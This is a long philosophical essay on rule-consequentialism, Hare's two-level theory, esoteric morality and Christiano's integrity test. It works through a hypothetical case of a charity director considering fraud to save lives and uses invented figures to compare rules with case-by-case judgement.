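| 100 | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 20,500 |

A low limit gives directors many opportunities to deceive themselves, while a high limit forbids many frauds that would have done good. With these figures, 100 is the best of the three limits, though 80 or 120 might do about as well. A calculation like this could therefore show that the limit should be nearer to 100 than to 10,000 without giving an exact number.

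This is an advantage over an ordinary threshold, which Ellis criticised because the prohibition and the case for breaking it have no common purpose. In rule-consequentialism they share one, since each is in the code because including it does good. Real figures for the table would be very hard to find, though, and Hooker and Fletcher admit that comparing codes involves an enormous amount of guesswork.

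Kahn thought that his definition fixed a precise limit. He imagined a demon who will torture 8,000,000 Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet, then reduced the number of victims one at a time until the lie was no longer permissible. Woollard thinks that the best code is unlikely to contain such a number, because it would be difficult to teach, which Kahn did not take into account. People would have to learn a separate figure for each rule and context, and see a great moral difference between two cases that differ by one victim. An arbitrary speed limit of 70 miles per hour is justified because many people drive every day and need a clear rule, but few people regularly have to decide whether to lie to a friend to prevent torture.

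Woollard worries that this argument may be circular. The theory is supposed to derive moral judgements from how hard rules are to teach, so that difficulty shouldn't depend on people finding some rules morally arbitrary. She suggests that the difficulty may instead come from incoherence, since a code that gives weight to a distinction without explaining it fits together badly. A simpler answer is that a rule children find baffling is harder to teach, whether or not their reaction is justified.

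If Woollard is right, the fraud is neither definitely permissible nor definitely forbidden at some values of n, and n = 50 may well be one of them. The code can still guide people's reactions in such cases. They might learn from it that blaming Ana would be inappropriate, whichever option she chose, but that she should feel some regret.

Richard Arneson asked why, if following a code into disaster is irrational, following it into a near disaster is not. One answer, suggested by the table, is that lowering the limit to include near disasters would also permit more mistaken and self-serving frauds, and below some point the harm they do outweighs the extra lives saved. This explains why the code has a limit, but it may not satisfy someone about to die in a near disaster.

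### Scale below the limit

Woodard argues that the disaster rule is not the only part of the code that responds to numbers, so the theory is sensitive to scale even when no disaster is in prospect. He considers a series of cases in which you can prevent a harm only by breaking a promise to celebrate a friend's birthday. The harm ranges from tiny to disastrous. In every case there is some reason to prevent the harm and some reason to keep the promise. The reason to prevent the harm gets stronger as the harm grows, until it outweighs the reason to keep the promise.

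Woodard thinks it is better to suppose that the code contains a general rule to prevent harm, or perhaps to promote the good, and that the disaster rule only marks the cases in which the reason given by this general rule overrides other reasons. The alternative is that a modest rule of beneficence gives us a reason to prevent small harms, while the disaster rule gives us a different reason to prevent large ones. Woodard objects that one kind of reason would then have to replace another exactly where the verdict changes, which would be a strange coincidence.

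Ana therefore has a stronger reason to take the money at n = 40 than at n = 11, even if the fraud is wrong at both. Someone who had internalised the code would find it harder to refuse at 40 and would look harder for an honest way to save the extra people. So the strength of her reasons depends on scale at every n, and the verdict does too once a disaster is at stake. The theory fits Ngo's definition of scope-sensitivity fairly well for breaches of rules.

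Rule consequentialism responds less well to scale when helping requires sacrifice from the agent. A code that demanded huge sacrifices would take great effort to teach, so Hooker limits how much each person must sacrifice for others over a lifetime. He makes an exception for extraordinary cases, such as saving a significant proportion of humanity. Robert Noggle objected that a person who had already reached the limit would be allowed to walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond to keep her own clothes clean.

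Woollard accepts the objection and proposes two duties. One is to contribute regularly to people in continuing need, and the other is to make substantial sacrifices in a crisis in which one is personally involved. Most people are rarely beside a drowning child, so the second duty can be strict without taking over anyone's life. But how much people must do then depends on proximity and personal encounter as well as on the number of lives at stake. Ana might have to use up her savings to rescue one child in front of her, yet be allowed to keep money that would save many distant people.

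### Whether exceptions would swallow the rule

The exception for disasters raises the question of why the code shouldn't include more exceptions. If stealing would do slightly more good than not stealing in some unusual situation, a rule against stealing except in that situation would seem to do better than the plain rule. If we add an exception for every such case, people who follow the code will do exactly what act-consequentialism requires. Rule-consequentialism would then reach the same verdicts in a more complicated way, including the verdict that Ana ought to take the money at n = 11.

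This argument assumes that people would apply each exception correctly. Suppose the code permits a false report whenever it would save more people, and 100 directors believe the exception applies to them. Seventy are right and each save two more people than the other charity would have, while thirty are wrong and each save ten fewer. The exception would improve the rule if directors used it only when it applied, but with these mistakes it saves 140 lives and loses 300. That is a net loss of 160 lives, even before counting the money spent on guarding against false reports.

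A long list of exceptions would also be hard to learn, and it would make people less confident that their property was safe. The disaster rule has these faults to a lesser degree, because it adds only one exception, which most people will rarely need. It also differs from act-consequentialism in practice, because it does not permit a theft or a lie for a small gain.

The reply succeeds for people as they are, but it makes the prohibition depend on their weaknesses. If directors never made mistakes and could learn any number of exceptions without effort, the best code might be very close to act-consequentialism. Hooker's formulation allows for something like this, since it leaves out any generation that comes after a development making complex or demanding codes much easier to teach. Some critics object that familiar moral rules are justified necessarily and not because of facts about human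 nature. A rule-consequentialist can answer that fraud is so harmful partly because people depend on one another's reports and cannot check them all. This is a good answer for most frauds, but it seems less adequate for killing, because most people would not expect a murder to become permissible just because the murderer could calculate its consequences more accurately.

### Why follow a rule when breaking it does more good

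If the code avoids collapsing into act-consequentialism, it sometimes forbids the act that would do the most good. Critics call this incoherent because they think a theory that selects rules for their good consequences must be committed to maximising the good, and so cannot consistently oppose an act that would maximise it.

Hooker replies that neither the theory nor a person who accepts it needs such a commitment. The theory consists of two claims, that the consequences of rules determine which rules are best and that the best rules determine which acts are wrong. These claims do not imply that people should always produce as much good as possible. Ana could be motivated by a desire to act in ways she can defend impartially. If she also believes that rule-consequentialism is the best account of which rules are impartially justified, she can refuse to file the false report without contradicting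 herself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this defence is weaker for people who accept the theory because they believe everything should be assessed by its consequences. They need to explain why they don't assess Ana's act that way too. Hooker starts instead from moral convictions that most people share, such as that it is wrong to lie or steal for a small gain. He argues that rule-consequentialism gives these convictions a single impartial justification, which W. D. Ross's list of separate duties does not.

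Another argument is that if everyone would agree on the same code under fair conditions, and that code would do the most good, then people have a reason to follow it that does not depend on maximising the good in each case. Philosophers disagree about what the fair conditions are. Harsanyi, for example, proposes that nobody choosing the code knows any specific facts about themselves.

These replies show that the theory is consistent, but the critics' question still has some force. Suppose that n = 20 and that this falls short of a disaster. Ten more people will die because Ana obeys a rule whose benefits would be the same if she secretly broke it. She can tell them that the best code forbids her to save them, but they may reasonably ask why she cares so much about the consequences of a code and so little, in this case, about the consequences of what she does. *On the Incoherence Objection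 to Rule-Consequentialism* similarly argues that the objection does not refute the theory but does reveal several theoretical drawbacks, which have to be weighed against those of rival theories.

*Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* makes a related complaint about the disaster rule, that Hooker does not explain precisely how this exception is compatible with the rest of his framework. Woodard's defence is persuasive. The exception is one of the rules in the code, and it is included for the same reason as the others, because it makes the code better. The exception would be incoherent only if Ana broke the code whenever she judged that doing so would do more good.

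### A code for a more honest world than ours

The code with the best consequences when about 90 per cent of people accept it may work badly when far fewer do. Hooker (2026) discusses this objection in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* as utopianism, or excessive idealisation. Pacifism is the usual example, since it would have excellent results if nearly everyone practised it but could be disastrous among aggressors.

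The problem also arises for charities. Suppose that directors who accept the code always file honest reports and the rest always file false ones. Auditing a report uses 1 unit of value and exposes any falsehood, while acting on a false report without auditing it loses 5. A director who audits none of 100 reports saves 100 units. If 90 per cent of the reports are honest, she loses 50 units to the false ones, for a net gain of 50. If only 60 per cent are honest, she loses 200, for a net loss of 100. A code chosen for a society where 90 per cent of reports are honest would tell her to trust every report, and obeying it would do a good deal of harm in a society where only 60 per cent are.

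Hooker's version is "fixed-rate" because it evaluates every code at a single level of acceptance. In 2006, Michael Ridge proposed a "variable-rate" version, which averages each code's expected value over every level of acceptance and selects the code with the highest average. The table compares three rules about reports under both versions, with the value of auditing every report set to zero. Teaching the third rule reduces its value by an extra 2 units because directors have to learn when it applies.

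| Rule | Value at 90% acceptance | Average from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every report | 50 | −147.5 |
| Audit every report | 0 | 0 |
| Trust reports only where more than 80% are honest | 48 | 8.5 |

The fixed-rate version selects the first rule, because at 90 per cent acceptance the third rule's condition takes effort to teach and makes no difference. Hooker rejected the assumption of full acceptance because it left no use for rules about punishment, and Ridge can object to the assumption of 90 per cent acceptance on similar grounds. The variable-rate version selects the third rule, which suits both societies.

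A fixed-rate theorist can reply that even if 90 per cent of all people were honest, some places would have many more liars than others, so the condition would often be worth teaching. Hooker and Fletcher give a more general reply to Ridge's own example. Ridge thinks that trying to convert others to good moral rules would be arrogant where 90 per cent already accept them but may be a duty where only 60 per cent do. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the code needs no special rule about this, because it already requires people to do good for others, up to a limit on self-sacrifice, and so requires converting people where that would do the most good. The disaster rule may require it too.

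The general rules help whenever the code leaves people free to adapt. They help less when a specific rule requires an act that does moderate harm in the actual world, because the harm may be too small to count as a disaster. If the code told directors to trust one another, a director in the dishonest society might have to tolerate many frauds before she could start auditing.

Hooker and Fletcher also raise three objections to Ridge's version, one of which is that a single extreme value can distort an average. In their example, code A is worth 100 at every level of acceptance, while code B is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 if half the population or 1 per cent does. The averages over these three levels are 100 and 101, so Ridge's test selects B, although A is better unless acceptance is universal. Ridge could give less weight to unlikely levels of acceptance, and Hooker and Fletcher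 concede that this would weaken the objection. Their own version is also vulnerable to extreme values. If B were worth 323 at 90 per cent and −10 at every other level, their fixed-rate test would select B because it uses only the value at 90 per cent.

The second objection is that the averages are impractical to calculate. Comparing three codes at every whole percentage would take 303 calculations, including the averages. Ridge replies that we can sometimes see without calculation that one code does better at almost every level, and Hooker relies on similar rough judgements.

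Finally, Hooker and Fletcher argue that Ridge's code would demand too much. Where almost nobody helps strangers, each additional helper can do enormous good, so the code would presumably require the few who accept it to make huge sacrifices. But it may not demand this much, because Ridge also counts the burden of teaching a code. If that burden keeps Hooker's code from being too demanding, it may do the same for Ridge's.

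None of this changes the verdict on Ana's fraud much. A rule against stealing is useful at most levels of acceptance, and few people think they may defraud others just because honesty is uncommon. Hooker and Fletcher do add, to discourage free riders, that the code does not require self-denying restraint towards people who refuse to show the same restraint in return. If the other charity had been taking Ana's money with false reports, this exception might release her from her duty to its directors. It is harder to see how it could release her from a duty to the ten people who depend on the money, since they have not cheated anybody.

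Other rule-consequentialists, including Tim Mulgan and Dale Miller, ask which code it would be best to teach to everyone, and let the level of acceptance be whatever that teaching would produce instead of choosing a percentage. This makes the theory less arbitrary and deals with a problem Holly Smith raised in 2010. She pointed out that the value of 90 per cent acceptance depends on what the other 10 per cent believe, since they might accept a very similar code or violently oppose the majority's. Anyone applying the teaching version has to predict the minority's beliefs along with everyone else's. But the code is still chosen for a society that has received the best moral education, so a director who deals with people who never received it may find that some of the code's rules do harm.

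## Standing rules as a way to save calculation

Rule-consequentialists judge whether an act is right or wrong by the best code of rules. Many act-consequentialists want people to follow much the same rules because they think people with settled habits will choose the best act more often than people who try to judge every act by its outcome. On this second view, a rule against fraud is part of a person's decision procedure, not part of the criterion of rightness.

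### Two levels of moral thinking

The best-known version is R. M. Hare's. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) distinguishes an intuitive level of moral thinking from a critical one. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles learnt from upbringing and experience, such as that one ought not to lie. At the critical level, they choose these principles and settle conflicts between them by working out what would be best for everyone affected.

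Hare derives the critical level from the logic of moral words. Anyone who says that Ana ought to take the money must say the same about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which he is one of the people who will die. Hare thinks that nobody can accept a judgement about all these positions unless it does the best, all in all, for everyone in them. Critical thinking therefore reaches the same verdicts as act-utilitarianism. (Nozick would object that this ignores the separateness of persons.)

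Hare's "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, would need only critical thinking. The "prole", at the other extreme, can't think critically and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone resembles both to some degree. How far Ana should trust her own calculations depends on how closely she resembles the archangel, and Hare doesn't think she can learn this from philosophy.

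People need simple principles partly because they can't learn very complicated ones, and partly because no two situations are exactly alike. Someone who decided afresh at each moment how to use the steering wheel and brake could hardly drive a car. For Ana, the most important reason is self-deception, which Parfit also feared. Hare thinks people easily "cook" their calculations, especially under stress, for instance by overlooking the indirect harms of a convenient lie.

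Hare objects to calling these principles "rules of thumb", because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt about it. In one of his examples, he smuggles a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lies to the border guards. He is sure that he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he didn't. His account of these principles also gives him a reply to cases like that of the sheriff and the riot. He argues that our intuitions are sound because they give good results in common cases, so it is not surprising that they clash with utilitarianism in a very rare one, and the clash does not show that utilitarianism is wrong.

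That reply depends on Hare's derivation of utilitarianism from the logic of moral words. Someone who doubts the derivation will need another reason to accept utilitarianism, most likely the conviction that it is better to save more people. But that conviction also comes from upbringing, so it is not obvious why we should keep it if we reject the conviction about the innocent man.

McDonough (1992) objects in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that intuitive principles conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would need critical thinking very frequently. Ana's situation supports him, because a principle against fraud conflicts with a principle of saving lives whenever n is above 10. Every apparently beneficial fraud would therefore require her to think critically, and that is when she is likely to manipulate the figures. Hare could answer that a good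 upbringing makes some principles stronger than others, so that Ana's aversion to fraud overrides a small gain without any calculation. But she would still need some idea of how large a gain should make her reconsider.

### Ordinary morality as an effective theory

Physicists use the term "effective theory" for a simpler model that approximates a fuller one and includes only what matters to the problem at hand. Someone who has only a pocket calculator to work out how to aim a gun should use Newtonian mechanics, because working up from quantum mechanics would fail badly. In *Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics*, Kulveit (2022) suggests that ordinary morality is related to consequentialism in the same way, in that it is accurate enough for the decisions people usually face and requires much less calculation.

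The argument for rules is that the consequences of a single lie are hard to predict or to check afterwards, while the consequences of many lies are easier to estimate. The argument for virtues is that people leave most of their decisions to their future selves, so each act affects both the world and the person who will make the next decision. Kulveit compares relying on a future self to taking a car that makes strange noises to a repair shop. The customer can't tell the mechanic what to do, and can't even describe the goal safely, since a reckless mechanic could stop the noise by removing part of the brake. The customer does better to look for a mechanic with the right qualities.

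On this view, a clever calculation that favours breaking a sensible rule such as "don't lie" is probably mistaken. Kulveit reports that recent advances in machine learning, together with pessimism about making AI safe, led some people to suggest extreme measures, comparable to sabotaging other people's work. He thinks these measures are clearly bad bets once one considers how others would respond and the effects on cooperation.

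The analogy is weaker on where the approximation fails. Physicists can calculate the error in an effective theory. At a tenth of the speed of light, for example, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is about 0.75 per cent too low, and the error grows at higher speeds. Nobody can do this for the rule against fraud, because nobody has the full consequentialist answer to compare it with. Kulveit admits that ethics has no simple account of which theory to use when, and that a confused calculation doesn't feel confused to the person making it.

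*We should choose between moral theories based on the scale*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, uses a similar analogy. A commenter there adds that the usefulness of everyday rules does not make them a separate source of moral truth. People who stop examining the rules may end up defending ones that exist because they helped our ancestors reproduce or because they keep some group in power. Kulveit could accept this, since he treats consequentialism as the more complete theory, but it means somebody has to keep checking the rules.

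### A thousand temptations

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a rule does better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose Ana is tempted on 1,000 occasions to break a rule. Breaking it would bring a gain of 20 in each of 50 cases and a loss of 10 in each of the other 950. Hare uses the same proportions in an example about seat belts. If a belt reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in 5 per cent, it is rational always to wear one. A driver can't tell beforehand which kind of collision she will have, but Ana may have some ability to tell helpful breaches from harmful ones.

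Suppose she judges 80 per cent of the cases of each kind correctly. She then breaks the rule in 40 of the helpful cases and gains 800, but she also breaks it in 190 of the harmful ones and loses 1,900. She would have done better by 1,100 by never breaking it. Of the 230 breaches that seem beneficial to her, only 40, or about 17 per cent, are. Helpful cases are so rare that the harmful cases she misjudges outnumber them.

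If her accuracy is a, she gains 1,000a and loses 9,500(1 − a). The two are equal when a = 9,500/10,500, or about 90.5 per cent. Case-by-case judgement does better than the rule only above that level.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, warns against counting only how often someone acts rightly, since the size of the gains matters too. Ana is right in 95 per cent of cases if she never breaks the rule, and in 80 per cent if she uses her own judgement. But if each helpful breach were worth 200 instead of 20, she would gain 8,000 by using her judgement and still lose only 1,900.

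An agent with 80 per cent accuracy breaks even when 40 times the gain equals 1,900, so at a gain of 47.5. Below that, Ana should follow the rule even when a breach looks beneficial. If the units are lives, she should refuse the fraud at n = 11 and at n = 50, where it seems to save 40 more people, and commit it at n = 1,000,000. This threshold resembles one of Zamir and Medina's, but it has an explanation that theirs lacked, since it depends on how often Ana is wrong, how rare good breaches are and how much harm the bad ones do.

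The calculation assumes that Ana's accuracy stays at 80 per cent however large the apparent gain is, which may well be false. A director who thinks she can save a million people has a stronger motive to ignore the flaws in her estimate. Hare's remarks about cooking suggest the same worry, though he offers no measurements. The gain has to exceed 190(1 − a)/a, where a is her accuracy. An apparent gain of 100 would therefore justify a breach at 80 per cent accuracy but not at 60 per cent, where the threshold is about 127. If Ana is right only half the time, her judgement is no better than chance and the threshold is 190. It need not rise further as long as one case in twenty is genuine, because at a gain of 190 even someone who broke the rule every time would break even.

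Lower accuracy therefore raises the threshold without making the rule absolute. The rule could become absolute in practice if genuine cases got rarer as the apparent gain grew. Suppose a breach that seems to gain 20 is genuine 1 time in 20, one that seems to gain 2,000 is genuine 1 time in 2,000, and the same pattern holds for other gains. At 80 per cent accuracy, 1,000 cases of any size still bring an expected gain of 800, while the expected loss rises from 1,900 towards 2,000, so no apparent gain would be large enough to justify a breach. Pascal's mugging is an extreme example, in which a larger promise is less believable. Fraud between charities may be partly like this, since Ana should suspect an error more if she is told that one transfer will save a million people than if she is told it will save 11.

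Ana could also become more accurate. Suppose she breaks the rule only when a colleague agrees, that the colleague also judges 80 per cent of cases correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. They then agree on a breach in 32 helpful cases and 38 harmful ones, gaining 640 and losing 380, so acting on their joint judgement now produces a net gain. But a colleague at the same charity probably shares Ana's wish for the money and will make many of the same mistakes. The other charity's staff would be better critics, but she can't consult them without revealing her plan to defraud them.

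### When the agent knows that a breach would help

The case for the rule in this model depends on Ana making mistakes. In the original two-charities case she knows n, so the rule prevents no error, and the criterion requires her to file the false report at n = 11. If deceptions count as bad, it also requires her to deceive her donor in the minimising variant. These views therefore do not contain a constraint in the strict sense, and only explain why a fallible director should usually act as if she accepted one.

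Hare would not regard this as a defect. He discusses a case by Bernard Williams in which shooting one innocent man would save nineteen others, and he thinks it shows only that decent people would accept the killing with the greatest repugnance, which a utilitarian can grant. This reply is reasonable when nineteen lives are at stake, but it is less convincing for a fraud that saves a single extra life, because many people think Ana ought not to commit it at all, however bad she would feel.

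Railton explains why a good person might refuse even then. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in the way that has the best outcomes but does not insist on any particular method of deciding. A timid employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise should ask without deliberating. Similarly, someone can acquire a disposition to help quickly in emergencies, although he will sometimes do worse than if he had stopped to think.

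In another of Railton's examples, the agent makes no mistake about the consequences. Juan and his wife Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan had been the kind of person who would send the money, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and he might have become more cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life. So perhaps he should have a character that sometimes leads him to do what he knows to be wrong.

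Ana's honesty could have the same defence. Suppose that a strictly honest director forgoes 10 lives over her career by refusing beneficial frauds, while one who commits fraud whenever she feels certain of the benefit loses 60 because her certainty is sometimes misplaced. Ana should then try to be the first kind of director. If she succeeds, she will refuse at n = 11 even when she does know the figures. On Railton's view, that refusal is wrong although it comes from the best character she could have. He does not adopt Robert Adams's suggestion that an act is a duty if and only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. That suggestion would make Ana's refusal right, but it would give up outcomes as the direct test of acts.

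The benefits of an honest character give Ana no reason to refuse now if she could file this one report and remain honest afterwards. Railton allows that in rare cases a single breach might destroy the disposition, and then the breach may not be right. If filing the report would turn Ana into a habitual fraudster and lead to 50 deaths later, refusing has the better outcome. If her honesty would survive the breach, the theory can explain why she refuses, and even why we should be glad that she is someone who would, but it can't show that she is right to refuse.

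Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton's solution fails for friendship too. They say that relationships differ in the conditions that govern them, so the problem extends beyond the agent's motives. Juan acts out of love, but he would seek a different sort of life if he thought this one morally indefensible. Railton's answer to this kind of worry is that a critic must show that the condition would damage the marriage. That seems fair, since many people would not want a spouse whose devotion could survive any moral objection.

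### Secret morality

If people achieve better outcomes when they don't think like consequentialists, consequentialism may imply that some of them shouldn't believe in it. Sidgwick accepted this. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet. *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2013) describes him as dividing society into enlightened utilitarians, who can live by refined and complicated rules with exceptions, and everybody else. Williams condemned this as "Government House utilitarianism" because it reminded him of colonial officials ruling by principles they kept from their subjects.

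Ana's fraud is the sort of act Sidgwick had in mind. It meets the criterion at n = 11 because nobody will find out, and publicly condemning all such frauds may meet it too. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, examine a less sinister use of the idea. If no individual's emissions are necessary or sufficient for the harms of climate change, they do not seem wrong under act-consequentialism. Voiron and Puumala ask whether a secret morality could help with this problem, presumably because it might be better if people believed their own emissions were wrong.

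Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, distinguishes esoteric theories from merely indirect ones like Hare's. A theory is esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions. Hare's theory advises people to use simple principles most of the time, but everyone may know what ultimately justifies those principles.

In the extreme case, a theory implies that everyone should disbelieve it. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton argues that this would not make consequentialism false. In the same way, a patient's chance of recovery may be 10 per cent even if believing it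 was 50 per cent would make him more likely to recover.

Some philosophers, including Bernard Gert, reply that a morality must by definition be something its followers can propose to everyone. Railton thinks this begs the question, since it exempts the teaching of a theory from being judged by its consequences. Others object that it is wrong to deceive people about morality, or unfair to judge them by standards they are not supposed to know. Consequentialists can answer that deception is usually but not always wrong, and that nobody need blame a person for following the standards she ought to have followed. These answers are consistent, but they mostly rely on consequentialism, so they will do little to persuade anyone who doubts it.

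Cholbi therefore looks for an objection that doesn't assume secrecy is wrong. A moral theory implies that some distribution of benefits and burdens is justified, and he argues that whether a burden is justifiable depends heavily on what the person who bears it could accept from her own point of view. He also thinks the parts of a theory are justified or unjustified together, so the whole theory must be open to public scrutiny. This gives the ten people who die when Ana takes the money a powerful complaint, because her plan depends on their never hearing the argument for it. A consequentialist might reply that parents can justifiably have a baby vaccinated even though it can't consider their reasons. But Ana is hiding her reasons from adults who could consider them.

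In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that the possibility of a secret morality helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even while we disapprove of some of its implications. Replying in *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker agrees that standard act-consequentialism implies that secrecy can affect what is right, because it judges acts of blaming and recommending by their consequences too. He also notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong consequentialist reasons for transparency in most circumstances. The two sides may therefore disagree about few actual cases.

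The error model supplies one of those reasons. In 1,000 tempting cases, someone who judges correctly 95 per cent of the time gains 950 and loses 475, so she does better by 475 than if she had followed the rule. Someone who judges correctly 80 per cent of the time does worse by 1,100. If Sidgwick's enlightened group contains only these two types, about 70 per cent must be the more accurate type for their secret exemption from the rule to do any good overall. The group would have trouble finding out whether it met that standard, because the people best placed to notice its mistakes would not know that its members were breaking the rule.

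## Deciding as if others could foresee the decision

Sidgwick's secret morality would let Ana commit the fraud at n = 11 because nobody will find out. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2016) proposed a decision procedure, the integrity test, that removes the advantage of secrecy. Like any act-consequentialist, he picks the option whose consequences he likes best. But when he imagines those consequences, he pretends that choosing an option makes everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

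### A secret worth keeping

Suppose a friend tells you a secret. Knowing it lets you help her, which is worth 30 units of good, and revealing it to someone else later would add 10. If you take her trust as given, revealing the secret yields 40 and keeping it yields 30, so you should reveal it. Under the integrity test, you must suppose she knew that you would reveal it, in which case she would have told you nothing. Revealing the secret then yields 0 and keeping it still yields 30, so you should keep it.

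Counting this loss seems odd, since she has already told you. *Integrity for consequentialists* explains the pretence as deciding as if you did not yet know whether she would confide in you. Promises work similarly. People usually make promises because they want others to rely on them, so a promiser who counts what would have been lost if others had known he would break his word will usually keep it.

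Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, had already built a similar idea into a moral theory. The theory recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. If it recommended betraying confidences, a friend who knew you followed it would not confide in you, so it recommends keeping them. Christiano argues that the theory isn't self-defeating, because any other recommendation would by definition have had worse consequences. This argument applies to the recommendation but not to the act, because betraying your friend still yields 40 once she has confided in you.

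Both proposals resemble rule-consequentialism. Nilekani defends a similar view in *Second Order Consequentialism*, using consequences to justify a moral theory and then using that theory to judge acts. But Hooker judges a code by what would happen if about 90 per cent of people accepted it, even if far fewer do. The 2013 theory bases its recommendation only on what that recommendation would bring about, so it need not require anyone to act as if the world were more honest than it is.

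To apply the integrity test to Ana, we have to distinguish knowing what kind of director she is from knowing which of her reports is false. If she would file a false report to save one extra life, she would have many chances to do so, and a charity that knew this about her would check every report. The transfer would fail and her donors would leave, so the test forbids the fraud at n = 11. If she would file one only when about a million lives depended on it, that might happen once in her career. People could know this about her and still believe her reports, including the false one, and many would not mind. The test therefore probably permits the fraud at n = 1,000,000. At n = 50, the answer depends on how often she would get the chance to save 40 extra people and how much others would resent it.

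So the test responds to scale, but Ana still has to calculate, because she must estimate other people's reactions as well as n. Christiano says he usually doesn't think about the calculation and just tries to act with integrity, which is closer to a settled habit. The test can also produce a constraint in the minimising variant, where Ana could deceive one donor to stop two other directors from deceiving theirs. She should refuse if her donors' knowledge that she would do this causes more harm than one deception. That is plausible because donors care whether their own director is honest, but the constraint would disappear if they didn't.

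### What trust actually depends on

Your choice cannot change what your friend believed before you made it. *Integrity for consequentialists* lists what shapes her beliefs about you, including her experience of you and of similar people, your reputation, her reasoning about what you might do, and what she infers about your character from your manner and body language. Together, these influences must add up to 100 per cent, and Christiano thinks that each gives you a reason to act with integrity. A betrayal damages your reputation and her opinion of people like you. When she predicts what you will do, she imperfectly simulates your reasoning, so her prediction depends partly on how you actually reason. And if she reads character without bias, she is more likely to expect a betrayal if you are disposed to betray her. He concludes that if you pretend your choice directly causes her belief, you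 will make basically the same decisions as if you added up the separate influences.

This argument confuses past trust with future trust. A betrayal can damage your later reputation, but not the one you had when your friend confided in you. If you pretend she could foresee your decision, you count a loss of 30 for a confidence you have already received. You would actually lose later confidences, which may be worth less if you are about to move abroad. Her judgment of your character raises a different problem, because she has already made it and your choice can't change it. Christiano acknowledges that some of his reasons count only if one rejects causal decision theory, which compares options solely by what they would cause.

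He has a separate argument about breaches that will probably stay hidden. Suppose Alice's trust is worth 100 units to Bob, and she has a 50 per cent chance of catching him if he cheats her. If he would lose 8 of those units when caught, his expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × 8 = 4. If her chance of catching him were 5 per cent, his expected loss would seem to fall to 0.4. But if discovery then changed her opinion of him ten times as much, he would lose 80 units, and his expected loss would again be 0.05 × 80 = 4.

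Christiano gives three reasons to expect this larger change. First, Alice needs a penalty ten times as large to deter cheating that she catches a tenth as often. Second, she has about a tenth as much evidence of how people behave when they are unlikely to be caught, so she learns more from each discovery. Third, people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he thinks he can get away with it, because they take this as better evidence of his real character.

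A larger loss can't always make up for a lower chance of discovery. If Bob would lose 20 units at a 50 per cent chance of discovery, he would have to lose 200 at a 5 per cent chance to keep the expected loss the same, but he has only 100 to lose. His expected loss would then be at most 5, compared with 10 for the more visible breach. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, it would be at most 0.1. A commenter on the post also pointed out that we can rarely tell how likely a wrongdoer thought he was to be caught. The argument gives people good reason to distrust the thought that they'll "probably" get away with something, but it doesn't make secrecy irrelevant.

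It fails completely for strangers who can never learn of the act, know nothing about the agent, and have never dealt with anyone like him. Christiano replies that such cases are extremely unusual, because every source of information has to fail at once, and he thinks the losses from cheating rise steeply as soon as a case is slightly less extreme. He also values integrity because it lets people make mutually beneficial deals without explicit commitments. If full integrity would be best for society and nearly full integrity would be best for him, he is happy to give up the small difference. This is generous when the loss is his own, but Ana can't be generous on behalf of the ten additional people who die if she refuses at n = 20 in a case where no trust is at stake.

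### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit described a case in *Reasons and Persons* where the agent's choice depends on being trusted but comes too late to cause that trust. I am stranded in the desert, and you, the only other driver, will take me home if you believe that I will pay you a reward when we arrive. If I always do what is best for myself, I know that I won't pay once I am home, because by then I will have nothing to gain by paying. I can't lie convincingly, so you can tell that I won't pay, and you drive away without me. I would have done better if I had been someone who would pay.

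Under updateless decision theory, which Christiano uses, I should pay. An updateless agent chooses a plan for every situation she might face, as if she did not yet know which one she was in. Before the driver decides, she can expect to be rescued and give up the reward if she plans to pay, or to be left in the desert if she doesn't. She sticks to the plan once she is home, even though the rescue can no longer be undone.

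The driver's judgement does not have to be perfect, as the example of the secret shows. Suppose your friend has probability a of correctly judging whether you would reveal it, and tells you only if she thinks you won't. The plan to keep the secret is worth 30a, and the plan to reveal it is worth 40(1 − a), since revealing it benefits you only if she has misjudged you. Keeping it is better whenever a is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

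Her mistakes also make the plan sensitive to scale. Let x be the gain from revealing the secret. Planning to reveal it is then worth (30 + x)(1 − a). If she is right 80 per cent of the time, planning to keep it is worth 24 and planning to reveal it is worth 0.2(30 + x), so you should plan to reveal it only if x is above 90. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, x has to be above 540. If she could foresee perfectly whether you would reveal this secret, no gain would be large enough, because she would never tell you a secret you were going to reveal.

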